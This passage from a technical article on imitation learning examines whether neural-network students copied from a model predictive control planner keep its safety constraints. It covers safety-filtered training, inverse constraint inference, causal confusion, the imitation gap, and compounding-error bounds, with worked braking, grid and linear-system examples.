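| Weighted penalty, weight 10 | 149 of 720 (21%) | 5.209 |
| Alternating steps, weight 10 | 7 of 720 (1.0%) | 5.139 |

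Safe labels more than halved the violations but did not eliminate them. Cao and Borrelli's theory suggests one reason. When a filter replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, the new label lies on the boundary of the safe actions. If a network can't fit every label exactly, the squared loss, which they call "indifferent to the constraints," penalizes an error toward the unsafe side no more than an equal error toward the safe side. This is most harmful for labels on the boundary, where even a small error toward the unsafe side violates the constraints.

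### Correcting the student's own actions

Cao and Borrelli address this problem by applying the filter to the student during training. After each imitation step, which moves the student's output towards the planner's actions, they take up to eight safety steps. In each safety step, the filter finds the safe action closest to the student's current output, and training moves the output towards that action. Once trained, the student runs without the filter.

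Suppose that in some state the planner brakes at 4.6 m/s² but only braking of 5 or more is safe. A clone of the filtered planner is trained towards a target of 5, and its loss is the same for 4.9 as for 5.1, although only 4.9 is unsafe. If training instead alternates between imitation and safety steps, the safety steps push an output of 4.9 towards 5 but leave 5.1 unchanged because it is already safe.

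A more common approach adds the two aims together. The loss becomes the imitation loss plus a weight $\lambda$ times the squared distance to the nearest safe action. In the same example, training minimises

$$\tfrac12 (u-4.6)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(5-u)^2 \quad \text{for } u<5,$$

which gives $u = 5 - 0.4/(1+\lambda)$. The student brakes at 4.8 when $\lambda = 1$ and at 4.96 when $\lambda = 9$, but never at 5. As with a planner's squared slack penalty, the slope of the penalty shrinks to zero at the boundary, while the imitation loss still pulls towards 4.6. Cao and Borrelli prove this for any finite weight on a squared penalty, provided the imitation loss still has a slope at the best safe solution. The remaining distance to the safe set equals the slope of the imitation loss at the action the student actually settles on, divided by $\lambda$.

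According to Cao and Borrelli's theory, raising the weight $\lambda$ requires shrinking step sizes roughly in proportion to $1/(1+\lambda)$ to keep training stable. When they followed this rule in the racing task with a weight of 10, the student failed to learn to drive and violated constraints in 271 of 360 episodes.

The bias was clear in a simpler problem, where a network plans 20 steps ahead for an object with a position and a speed. The network's target was close to the edge of the allowed range. With a penalty, violations occurred in 49% of episodes at a weight of 10, 10% at a weight of 100, and 1% at a weight of 1,000. With alternating steps, the rate was 0% or 1% for every budget of safety steps tested.

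In racing, the bias can't be the main explanation. If it were, a larger weight should make the student safer, but raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 10 increased violations from 5.8% to 21%. A large weight may make the network harder to train. The two methods also used different optimisers for their safety terms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alternating rather than adding.

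Alternating still had a large advantage once its own weight, which sets the size of the safety steps, was high enough. At a weight of 10, four of the six networks had no violations and the other two had five and two. The penalty method still had 41 violations in 720 episodes when given as many filter calls per batch. At weights of 1 or less, alternating did somewhat worse than the penalty, with 137 violations in 1,080 episodes against 98. Violations also rose from 7 to 44 in 720 episodes when Cao and Borrelli kept the safe targets fixed during each block of safety steps instead of recomputing them before every step.

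### What the theory covers, and where the gain came from

Cao and Borrelli analyse the method as an approximate form of projected gradient descent, which takes a step to reduce the loss and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. But training changes the network's weights, and every weight affects the actions in many states, so correcting the action in one state also changes the actions in others.

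Their theorem measures the disturbance with a number $\kappa_S$, which is 0 when a safety step moves the actions straight towards their safe targets and approaches 1 when almost all of the change goes elsewhere. If $\kappa_S$ stays below 1 and each step is long enough, every safety step multiplies the remaining distance to the safe set by a factor below 1. That distance then goes to zero if the number of safety steps grows slowly during training. The theorem also bounds how far the result is from the best safe imitation, but only if $\kappa_S$ plus a similar number for the imitation steps is below 1.

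This guarantee covers the training states only, which is why Cao and Borrelli say a run-time filter "remains a sensible fallback".

The conditions also fail in the racing task. The filter rarely had to change the student's action, and 88% to 95% of the squared change the safety steps made to the network's actions fell on states that needed no correction. The estimated $\kappa_S$ is about 0.94 or more. Even at 0.94, eight ideal safety steps are guaranteed to remove only about 39% of the remaining distance. The filter's set of certified actions isn't convex either, though the theory assumes it is.

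Most of the method's gain came through the data it accumulated. Cao and Borrelli took the data from one alternating run and trained new networks on it from scratch, using plain imitation and no safety steps. These networks had violations in 13 of 360 episodes, close to the 9 in 360 for students trained with the same alternating scheme. Networks trained the same way on data from a plain cloning run had violations in 110 of 360.

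The safety steps were largest early in training, when they changed how the student drove and so which states the planner labelled. The planner's own actions were safer in those states. But the labels still came from the unfiltered planner, which left the track in a quarter of its own episodes.

This weakens the first premise as an argument that copying must fail, because a loss with no constraint in it produced a fairly safe student once the training states were right. But finding those states required a filter that contained the constraint, and 13 violations in 360 episodes is far from a guarantee. Cao and Borrelli didn't repeat the test on data from the penalty runs, so it's unclear whether the penalty did worse because its runs collected worse data.

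### Would a perfect copy keep every constraint?

One objection is that all these failures come from imperfect copying. If the student always did what the planner would do, then from the same starting state it would take the same actions and reach the same states at every step. It would therefore satisfy every constraint the planner satisfies, even though it contains none of them.

The argument is valid, but perfect imitation requires the student to match the planner's actions in every state the student can reach, including states it reaches after a gust of wind. Zero training loss doesn't guarantee this, as the student that always brakes at 5 m/s² shows. The student also needs the same information as the planner. If the solver starts from its previous plan, its answer may depend on that plan as well as on the current state. The planner itself must also be safe, and Cao and Borrelli's unfiltered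 planner is not.

Training normally minimizes the average error, so a policy can still make large errors in particular states. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, fit a network to 1,000 samples of a wavy curve. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest was 0.19. For the same reason, *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (2026), which approximates an MPC planner, warns that mean squared error alone can be a misleading measure of a copy's accuracy.

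Berner and colleagues also prove that the worst error can be extremely expensive to control. Suppose the function to be copied is itself a network with $d$ inputs between 0 and 1, $L$ layers of width up to $3d$, and weights no larger than $c$. To guarantee an error below 1/1024 everywhere, any learning method needs at least

$$m \ge 2^d \, c^{dL} \, (3d)^{d(L-2)}$$

samples, even if it chooses each sample in the light of the previous ones. With six inputs, four layers and $c=2$, that is about $10^{24}$. A small average error needs vastly fewer samples.

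This is a worst case over every network of that shape, and a planner's policy may be much more regular. If the dynamics and constraints are linear and the cost is quadratic, the policy consists of flat pieces that engineers can calculate exactly and store in a table. The table copies the policy perfectly, so it keeps every constraint the planner keeps. But engineers get it by solving the planner's optimisation problem in advance for every state, and *Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC via the Exact Q-Loss* notes that no exact representation is available for nonlinear MPC.

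Training may not find a network that copies the planner exactly, even when one exists. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that student networks with enough capacity to match their teachers still failed to do so on the training data, even when training began slightly closer to a known solution. If the planner jumps between passing left and passing right, no continuous network can copy it exactly, because the network's error somewhere near the jump must be at least about half the size of the jump.

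Control engineers therefore tend to assume that the copy will be imperfect. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) says that approximate MPC generally loses its guarantees of constraint satisfaction, and tries to recover them by bounding the error. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) calls perfect approximation unattainable and also works with a maximum error. The error always has a maximum when the planner's and the network's actions are both bounded, but that maximum may be too large to be useful. How much error is tolerable depends on the planner. For example, a planner that aims to stop half a metre before the wall brakes at 5.26 m/s², so a student that brakes steadily at up to 0.26 m/s² less still stops in time.

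## How much a planner's actions reveal about its constraints

An action-matching loss doesn't include the planner's constraints, but the planner's actions depend on them, so a learner might still infer them from its behaviour. The second premise of the case against inheritance is that the learner can't do this, because more than one set of constraints fits the same actions. The extent to which this is true depends on which actions the learner sees and what else it knows.

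Inverse constraint learning methods try to recover an unknown constraint from demonstrations by an expert that obeyed it. Most of them also use the expert's objective, which plain behaviour cloning ignores, so plain cloning cannot distinguish between constraints that even these methods cannot tell apart.

### Constraints that leave no trace

Take again the planner that minimises $(z-2)^2$, this time subject to $z \le b$, and a learner who knows the cost but sees only the chosen $z$. At the optimum there is a number $\lambda \ge 0$, called the multiplier, that measures how hard the limit pushes on the solution. It satisfies

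$$2(z-2) + \lambda = 0, \qquad \lambda\,(z-b) = 0 .$$

If $b = 1$, the planner picks $z = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$. The learner can infer the limit, since without it the planner would have picked $z = 2$. If $b = 3$, the planner picks $z = 2$ and $\lambda = 0$. It would do the same with $b = 5$ or no limit, so the learner cannot distinguish these cases.

The second equation, known as complementary slackness, means that a limit with room to spare has a multiplier of zero. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) applies the same condition at every step of a robot's path. Recovery theorems often assume that the expert reached the limit. The one in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026), for example, assumes that some demonstration sits exactly at each limit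 to be recovered.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of a rule that demonstrations did not reveal. Their simulated agents crossed a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. One of the rules banned diagonal moves up and to the left. Their method had not found this ban after 100 demonstrations, because an agent heading right would rarely make that move even without the ban.

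A constraint can also affect the planner's choice even when the chosen route never comes near it. If a bridge is closed, the planner may take a road far from the bridge. The multiplier is zero along that road because no small change to the route would reach the bridge, but the planner would have taken a different route if the bridge had been open. A learner has to compare the route with very different alternatives to notice the closure.

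### Two rules that fit the same route

A robot moves on a 3-by-3 grid. A straight move has length 1, a diagonal move has length $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, and the planner takes the shortest route that avoids forbidden cells. In the only recording, the robot goes from A1 to C1 through B2.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 2 | unknown | visited | unknown |
| 1 | start | forbidden | goal |

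The recorded route has length 2.83. Going straight through B1 would have had length 2, so a learner who knows that the planner minimizes length can conclude that B1 is forbidden. No other route is shorter than the recorded one, so the recording gives no information about the five remaining unknown cells. Of the $2^9 = 512$ possible sets of forbidden cells, 32 are consistent with the recording.

One of those 32 sets forbids only B1, and another forbids both B1 and B3. The planner's actions in the first recording are the same under both sets, but its route from A3 to C3 would differ. It would drive straight through B3 under the first set and detour through B2 under the second. A student that copied that recording has no basis for choosing between the two sets.

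If the learner doesn't know the cost, it can't be sure that B1 is forbidden. A planner that only adds a penalty of 0.9 for entering B1 would take the same detour, since $2 + 0.9$ is more than 2.83. If something blocks B2, the lowest-cost route that avoids both cells goes through B3, with a cost of 4.83. The planner with a hard constraint takes that route, while the one with the penalty drives through B1 at a cost of 2.9. The learner therefore can't tell from recordings of the original route whether a guardrail is a hard constraint or a term in a weighted sum.

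### What constraint inference can recover

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turns the reasoning about B1 into a general method. The method assumes the learner knows the cost function and the dynamics, and the demonstrations are close to optimal. Any lower-cost path that satisfies the known constraints must therefore break the unknown one, or the expert would have taken it. The method samples such paths and looks for unsafe sets that include at least one state from each sampled path but no demonstrated state.

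In a test on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, there were $2^{25}$ possible sets of forbidden cells, or about 34 million. After four demonstrations, 256 sets were consistent with the cells the expert had visited. Taking into account the lower-cost paths the expert did not take left 3. These three sets differ on two cells, and no choice of start and goal produces a lower-cost path through only one of them, so more demonstrations with the same cost function would not show which set is correct.

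Chou and colleagues also prove that if the system moves at most $\Delta x$ in one step, a learner using their method can establish that a state is unsafe only if it lies within $\Delta x$ of the edge of the unsafe region. A path that does better than the demonstration on the planner's objective proves only that at least one of its states is unsafe. The learner can single out that state only if every other state on the path is safe, and a path cannot reach a state deeper inside the region without stopping at another unsafe state on the way. Demonstrations can therefore reveal where the face of a wall is but not how thick the wall is. This matters little for a car that cannot get inside the wall without first hitting it.

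When several rules remain, a method needs a way to choose among them. Scobee and Sastry assume that the expert takes a path with probability proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is the path's reward. They look for the constraint that excludes paths with the highest total probability without excluding any demonstration. If any constraint is allowed, the method forbids everything the expert didn't do, which in the small grid means all six unvisited cells. They avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time and stopping when the fit barely improves. In a test with 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle, the method found the obstacle but also marked three other cells as forbidden.

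The method requires every demonstration to obey the constraint, so it could not have learned the track limits from Cao and Borrelli's unfiltered racing planner unless someone first removed the episodes that violated them. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same likelihood problem. According to Zhang and colleagues, such methods can represent complicated constraints with neural networks, but they usually learn by trial and error and may break the constraint while learning.

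A recovered rule may also fit only the expert's machine. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers every state from which a crash is inevitable, not just the wall. Those are the states with $v^2 > 16d$ for the braking car, and $v^2 > 20d$ for a car that can brake at 10 m/s². At 20 m/s the first car needs 25 metres to stop and the second only 20, so a rule learned from the first would make the second brake earlier than it needs to. In their simulations, they learned unsafe regions from about 200 demonstrations each of an agile vehicle and a sluggish one driving round the same obstacle, and the regions differed roughly as the theory predicts. This is not a problem when a planner is copied onto the same car.

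### Varied demonstrations and known costs

Recording more kinds of task is an obvious way to narrow down the possible rules. On the small grid, if B1 is the only forbidden cell, three more routes are enough: A3 to C3, A1 to A3, and C1 to C3. The planner takes each in a straight line, which shows that the remaining five cells are allowed, so only one of the 512 possible rules fits.

Identifying the rule is harder when it can take any form. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) considers constraints that assign a number to every combination of state and action. It proves that a learner can identify such a constraint, up to scale, from as many optimal experts as there are combinations, provided that each expert reaches the constraint's limit and none behaves like a mixture of the others. With 9 cells and 8 moves, that would take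 72 experts. Four routes are enough on the grid only because the learner already knows that the rule is a list of forbidden cells.

Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too much to ask for and settle for a guarantee about new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. If $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate constraints and $T$ the length of a task, then on the order of

$$K \approx \frac{(2T)^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}$$

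tasks are enough to estimate how well every candidate does to within $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. A policy that plans under the learned constraint is then nearly as safe as the expert on average, though it may still violate the constraint on rare tasks.

Their experiment shows how much a variety of tasks helps. A simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze and was penalized for walking through its walls. From demonstrations of one task, the method learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks, but with demonstrations of all ten it roughly recovered the real maze. Learning a separate constraint for each task and combining them afterwards did not work, so the method had to learn from all the tasks together. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse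 Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the same approach to learn functions that measure how safe a state is.

Knowing the planner's objective also helps reveal its constraints. Zhang and colleagues fit a dynamics model to safe demonstrations and make small random changes to the expert's actions. If the model predicts that a changed sequence would earn more reward than the expert's, they treat that as evidence that the sequence violates a constraint. As with Chou and colleagues' use of higher-scoring paths, this inference is sound if the expert is globally optimal and the predictions are exact, but neither condition holds exactly in practice.

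In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions averaged 0.707 as a share of the two regions combined. The main rival method averaged 0.425, even though it also had extra data that could include violations. On five simulated robots, policies trained with the learned constraint had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than those trained with the rival's. But one robot still broke the constraint in about 15 of every 1,000 steps, down from 82.

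Some methods imitate an expert without inferring its constraints. In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) train a student to earn a known reward while keeping its actions close to the expert's in the demonstrated states. This avoids choosing between candidate rules, but in other states the student has only the reward and its own extrapolation to guide it. Their later paper, *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), describes the remaining trade-off between staying conservative and pursuing rewards through steps that may be unsafe.

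Engineers who copy their own planner have an easier problem than any of these researchers. They know the cost, the dynamics and the constraint, and they can generate unlimited demonstrations, including tasks in which the constraint changes the planner's choice. The actions alone will still fit more than one rule, but the remaining rules may differ only in states the student never reaches. If the engineers record only ordinary operation, those rules may also differ in states the student does reach.

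### Learning from the wrong cue

Even when the data contain enough information, a student can base its actions on something other than the planner's reason. Suppose a recording with ten samples a second shows a car cruising for 8 seconds and then braking for 2 seconds to stop at a wall. The student's camera shows a dashboard light that comes on one sample after braking begins. The rule "brake when the light is on" agrees with the planner in 99 of the 100 samples. But when a student that follows this rule drives alone, the light is off at the start and comes on only after braking, so the student never brakes and the car hits the wall at full speed.

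De Haan and colleagues identified this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Braking causes the light to turn on, but a network trained only to predict actions cannot determine that. As *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains, their remedy first trains policies for many hypotheses about which inputs cause the expert's actions, then uses targeted interventions to find the right one.

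The misleading cue can also be the planner's previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes students that infer this action from several past observations and repeat it. This produces a low training loss because a planner often takes the same action twice in a row. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a related failure in which a student that receives its own speed as input learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

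More data does not always help. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* examines a design in which the network's input already contains part of the answer it has to predict, so copying that part solves the training problem exactly. The paper calls causal confusion a persistent hazard because most fixes have dealt with one instance at a time, and it notes that some earlier work blames covariate shift instead. Both diagnoses are reasonable for the dashboard light. The student relies on the wrong input, and it fails because the recording has only one sample in which the car should brake while the light is off.

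Varied demonstrations help if they break the link between the cue and the action. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to find a cup by looking at the bowl that always stands beside it. Adding more demonstrations would expose the mistake only if the bowl moved in some of them. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find misleading inputs, then hides them from the student. On two simple control tasks, this student performed nearly as well as one whose misleading inputs a person had removed.

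*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth et al., 2025) found the same weakness in networks trained to copy a planner in the CARLA driving simulator. The networks received the next point on their route as an input, and since the planner usually drives towards that point, they learned to do so too. When the point lay in the next lane, a network would steer hard towards it regardless of traffic, and it did the same when the point was inside an obstacle. The shortcut also pulled the car back after it strayed from the route. When Nguyen and colleagues weakened the shortcut, the car left its route more often, but its overall score rose.

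### When the planner sees more than the student

In a simulator, a planner can read the exact position of every car and pedestrian, including those hidden from a camera. Suppose a pedestrian is standing behind a parked van on one pass in 20. The planner brakes at 5 m/s² on that pass and not at all on the others. A student policy that imitates the planner from camera images receives the same input on all 20 passes. Training with squared error therefore leads it to brake at the average, 0.25 m/s², every time, which is too weak to protect the pedestrian.

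Letting the student represent several options can keep it from averaging two safe plans, but it doesn't solve this problem. The student would brake hard on one pass in 20 regardless of whether a pedestrian was behind the van, so it would have only a 5% chance of braking when one was there. The safe choice for a driver who can't see behind the van is to slow down every time. The planner never demonstrates this because it always has information on whether anyone is there.

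*Racing the Clock* (2026), which trains robots to search buildings for objects, describes this imitation gap in terms of the expert's actions averaged over what the student cannot observe. *RAIL* (2026) calls the gap irreducible in its test environments and concludes that copying an unconstrained teacher is not enough. Memory can help if the hidden object was visible earlier. For instance, *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) gives the student a history of its observations.

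Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the gap matters for driving. They changed an existing CARLA planner so that it ignored road users outside the student's camera view. The modified planner also drove more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and left more room for oncoming cars when turning across traffic. They then trained the same network on the same amount of data from each version of the planner.

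On 36 routes of about 2 kilometres, the student's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100, but on much shorter routes it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The planner's own score hardly changed in either case, so a planner's performance is a poor guide to how well a student can learn from it. Nguyen and colleagues changed the planner's view and its caution together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The driving score is also only an indirect measure of whether the student kept its constraints, because it multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty that grows with each infraction.

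A planner can still be a useful teacher when it has information the student lacks. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) cites earlier driving research in which students that copied such a planner did much better than students that learned from raw sensors alone. But if a constraint depends on information the student can't observe, more recordings of the same planner can't make the student respect it as reliably as the planner does. Engineers have to give the student better sensors or make the planner act only on what the student can observe.

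Nguyen and colleagues did both, and also changed how the network received its route and trained it on more data. Their best student scored 62 on the longer routes, and the planner scored 73. They attribute most of the remaining difference to behaviour cloning itself, because small errors build up and the student has not learned to recover once it leaves the route.

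## How small errors lead a copied policy into unfamiliar states

A student's mistakes affect what it sees next. If it steers slightly too far left, a tenth of a second later the car may be in a state the planner never visited. The student has no recorded action to copy there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too, and the car may end up even further from the training data. Covariate shift is the difference between the training states and the states the student reaches through its own actions. Compounding error is the resulting growth of small errors.

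The third premise of the case against inheritance depends on this process. Researchers have proved that under some assumptions longer runs do no extra harm, and that under others the error can double at every step.

Most of these results bound how far the student's path or total cost departs from the planner's, but a departure doesn't necessarily break a constraint. A car that drives 30 centimetres to the left of the planner's path stays on the road if the planner had a metre to spare, but goes off it if the planner cut a bend with only 10 centimetres to spare.

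### One wrong action in a thousand

Ross and Bagnell proved the classic result in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). They trained student policies to play two video games, and in one of them, Mario Bros., the expert was a near-optimal planner. Their proof only considers whether each action matches the expert's, which suits a game with a few buttons.

Let $T$ be the number of steps in a run (not how far ahead the planner looks). Let $\varepsilon$ be the student's error rate, meaning how often it picks a different action from the planner, averaged over the states in the planner's runs.

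Suppose the student and the planner start from the same state. As long as the student has matched every action so far, it is still on the planner's path. Its first wrong action therefore happens in one of the planner's states, where the measured error rate applies. If the error rate at step $t$ is $\varepsilon_t$, the chance that the student ever departs from the planner is at most

$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_T = T\varepsilon .$$

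Nothing is known about the student's behaviour after that, so the proof assumes the worst. If each step has a cost of at most 1, a departure adds at most $T$ to the total, so the expected extra cost is at most $T\varepsilon \times T = T^2\varepsilon$.

To apply this to a constraint the planner never breaks, let each step count as 1 if it breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise. With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the student breaks the constraint in at most 10 steps per run on average, and the chance that it does so at all is at most 10%. In the worst case, one run in ten breaks the constraint at all 100 steps. For a hard constraint, such as not hitting a wall, the 10% bound is more useful because even one violation is bad enough.

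The error rate alone can't give a better bound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe problems in which the extra cost grows with $T^2\varepsilon$. The worst case arises when all the errors fall on the first step. A student that errs on that step in one run out of ten, and nowhere else on the planner's path, has an average error rate of one in a thousand over 100 steps. If the errors are instead independent and equally likely at every step, the chance of leaving the planner's path is 9.5% and the expected number of bad steps is at most 4.9.

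These bounds become useless on long runs unless the student is extremely accurate. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. For the bound on the chance of a violation in that hour to stay at 10%, the student can differ from the planner only about once in 360,000 decisions. If it differs once in a thousand decisions, the bound reaches 100% after 100 seconds.

But a departure need not break a constraint. The student that brakes at 6 m/s² departs from the planner immediately and stops well short of the wall. A departure also does less harm if the student can get back on course. One way to teach it to recover is to have the planner label the states the student reaches, as DAgger does.

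### Longer runs also contain more data

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound makes long runs look much harder to copy than short ones, but only if the error rate $\varepsilon$ stays the same as runs get longer. The error rate may fall, because a longer recording also gives the student more actions to learn from.

Suppose an engineer has a finite list of candidate policies, $\Pi$, one of which is exactly the planner's policy. The engineer records $n$ runs and keeps any candidate that matches every recorded action. A candidate that departs from the planner somewhere in a run with probability $p$ survives all $n$ recordings with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. It follows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every surviving candidate has

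$$p \le \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} .$$

The bound doesn't depend on the length of the run. With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.01$, about 1,840 recorded runs are enough to reduce the chance of departing to 1%, whether each run lasts 100 steps or 10,000. The planner never breaks the constraint, so the student's chance of breaking it is also at most 1%.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a more general result for students trained with log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the expert's action. If the expert is deterministic and a run's total reward can vary by at most $R$, the student falls short of the expert by at most about $R\ln|\Pi|/n$. If a run's reward is $-1$ when it contains a violation and 0 otherwise, then $R = 1$ and the bound again does not depend on $T$. If each step can contribute as much as 1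 to the total, then $R = T$ and the bound grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$.

The result requires the set of candidates to include the expert's policy and the student to use the same network at every step. With a separate network for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the quadratic growth returns. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With rewards scaled so that runs of different lengths were comparable, the students did no worse on longer runs, and in the Atari game they did slightly better.

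The older bound still holds. An engineer who has trained a student and measured its error rate needs $T\varepsilon$ to bound the student's chance of departing from the planner. Foster and colleagues' result concerns how quickly that error rate falls as recordings accumulate.

Without shared structure between states and steps, the quadratic growth is unavoidable. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) study problems with $|S|$ states, where knowing the right action in one state need not help predict the right action in another. They prove that every learner has some problem on which it falls short of the expert by about $|S|T^2/n$, even if it can ask the expert for help during its own practice runs. Behaviour cloning matches this bound up to a constant factor. Any finite set of recordings will miss a few rare states, where the student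 has to guess, and a wrong guess can spoil the rest of the run.

Rajaraman and colleagues also show that in Ross and Bagnell's example, a clone that has seen a single recorded run copies the expert perfectly. The example proves that a given error rate can greatly worsen performance, but it doesn't prove that cloning will produce a student with that error rate, as is commonly assumed.

The limit improves when the method uses the dynamics, which plain cloning doesn't do. An engineer who copies an MPC planner usually knows them. Rajaraman and colleagues' method copies the expert in the recorded states, and in other states it uses the dynamics to choose actions that keep the student's overall mix of states close to the expert's. The shortfall is then at most about $|S|T^{3/2}/n$, so for a run of 100 steps the factor of 10,000 falls to 1,000.

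### When actions cannot match exactly

This all assumes that the student can choose exactly the same action as the planner, which is realistic for the buttons in a game but not for a steering angle. In a simple example from Simchowitz and colleagues, a learner estimates a smooth curve from $n$ exact samples. Its typical error falls to about $1/n$, but its chance of getting a new value exactly right is zero. Similarly, a steering student may be within a hundredth of a degree everywhere and still have $\varepsilon = 1$, so the bound on its chance of departing exceeds 100%.

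For continuous actions, what matters is how large the errors are and whether they grow. Let $e_t$ be the car's sideways distance from the planner's path. Suppose each step multiplies the existing deviation by $a$ and the student's latest error adds another millimetre:

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + 1 \text{ mm}.$$

Students that make equally small errors can deviate by very different amounts, depending on $a$. If $a = 0.9$, the deviation never exceeds 1 centimetre. After 100 steps, it reaches 10 centimetres if $a = 1$ and 2.6 metres if $a = 1.05$. On a road whose edges are 2 metres from the centre line, a planner that drives along the centre never breaks the constraint, but the student with $a = 1.05$ leaves the road at step 95.

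An engineer could make exact matches possible again by dividing the steering range into bins and rounding each action to its bin. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, study how this rounding affects a run of $T$ steps. If disturbances to the expert's path die out and the student's action probabilities change gradually from state to state, the performance lost to rounding grows at most in proportion to $T^2$ times the rounding error, rather than exponentially.

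Some binning methods learn a set of representative actions from the data and can round two nearly identical actions to very different ones. Cao and Xie construct a stable system in which such a scheme has a tiny average rounding error on the expert's states but loses a fixed amount of reward per step when it runs. Fixed-width bins avoid this because they never change an action by much. But even a small change can break a constraint, as when the bins round the braking planner's 5 m/s² to 4.9 and the car hits the wall.

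### Two systems that the same student cannot control

The growth factor $a$ depends on the student as well as the machine. A machine is stable if it recovers from small disturbances. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a machine can become unstable when a student controls it, even if it is stable both on its own and with the planner in control.

They construct problems in which the expert and the dynamics are smooth and deterministic, and in which a learner can imitate the expert on its own states with a small error $\varepsilon_n$. For any method that produces smooth, deterministic students, there is at least one such problem on which the error in closed loop is expected to be at least a constant times

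$$1.05^{T}\,\varepsilon_n ,$$

until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how sharply the student's actions may change. The factor doubles about every 14 steps and is 131 at step 100. It makes no difference whether the learner uses behaviour cloning, tries to infer the expert's goals or has access to the rewards, as long as it learns only from the recorded data.

The proof relies on two systems that look the same in the recordings. The state has two parts, $p$ and $q$, and the controller sets $u_1$ and $u_2$. With one choice of constants, the systems are

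$$\text{A:}\quad p_{t+1} = 1.2\,p_t + 0.3\,q_t + u_1, \qquad q_{t+1} = -0.3\,p_t + 0.6\,q_t + u_2$$

$$\text{B:}\quad p_{t+1} = -0.95\,p_t + 0.3\,q_t + u_1, \qquad q_{t+1} = 0.6\,q_t + u_2 .$$

Both return to zero without control input. In A, a positive $p$ would grow by 20% a step on its own, but it also lowers $q$, which brings $p$ back down.

System A's expert sets $u_1 = -1.2p - 0.3q$ and $u_2 = 0.3p$, and system B's expert sets $u_1 = 0.95p - 0.3q$ and $u_2 = 0$. Each expert brings $p$ to zero in one step in its own system. In these recordings $p$ is always zero, so both experts appear to follow the same rule, $u_1 = -0.3q$ and $u_2 = 0$, and $q$ shrinks by 40% a step in both systems. The recordings can't be used to tell which system the student will have to control.

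The student learns to set $u_1 = -0.3q$, but it also needs some response to $p$. If the student is smooth, that response is roughly $kp$ for small values of $p$, where $k$ is a fixed number. The deviation then follows

$$p_{t+1} = (1.2 + k)\,p_t \;\text{ in A}, \qquad p_{t+1} = (-0.95 + k)\,p_t \;\text{ in B}.$$

The deviation shrinks in A only if $k$ is between $-2.2$ and $-0.2$, and in B only if $k$ is between $-0.05$ and $1.95$, so no value works for both. At the best compromise, $k = -0.125$, the deviation grows by 7.5% a step in either system. Copying $-0.3q$ cancels the effect of $q$ that used to steady system A, and the student hasn't learned the correction that the expert used in its place.

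In the full construction, some runs start in a region where the expert's action is a complicated function that the student can learn only approximately, and the student's error there moves $p$ slightly away from zero. If the error is 0.001, $p$ grows by 7.5% a step and exceeds 1 after 96 steps. The compromise student would therefore violate a constraint that $p$ must stay between $-1$ and $1$, although neither expert ever comes close to violating it.

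The general theorem is about error, so it doesn't imply that every constraint fails. The student might still satisfy a constraint whose limit lies beyond the ceiling on the error. But Simchowitz and colleagues also prove a version in which the expert's cost is always zero and the student's cost exceeds the growing bound with at least some fixed probability. This resembles a constraint that the expert always satisfies and the student often violates.

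In simulations on a system of this kind, the student's deviation increased during training while its error on held-out expert data fell. Applying no control or random control caused larger errors at first but eventually did better than every trained student, because the system recovers by itself.

### How a student can escape exponential growth

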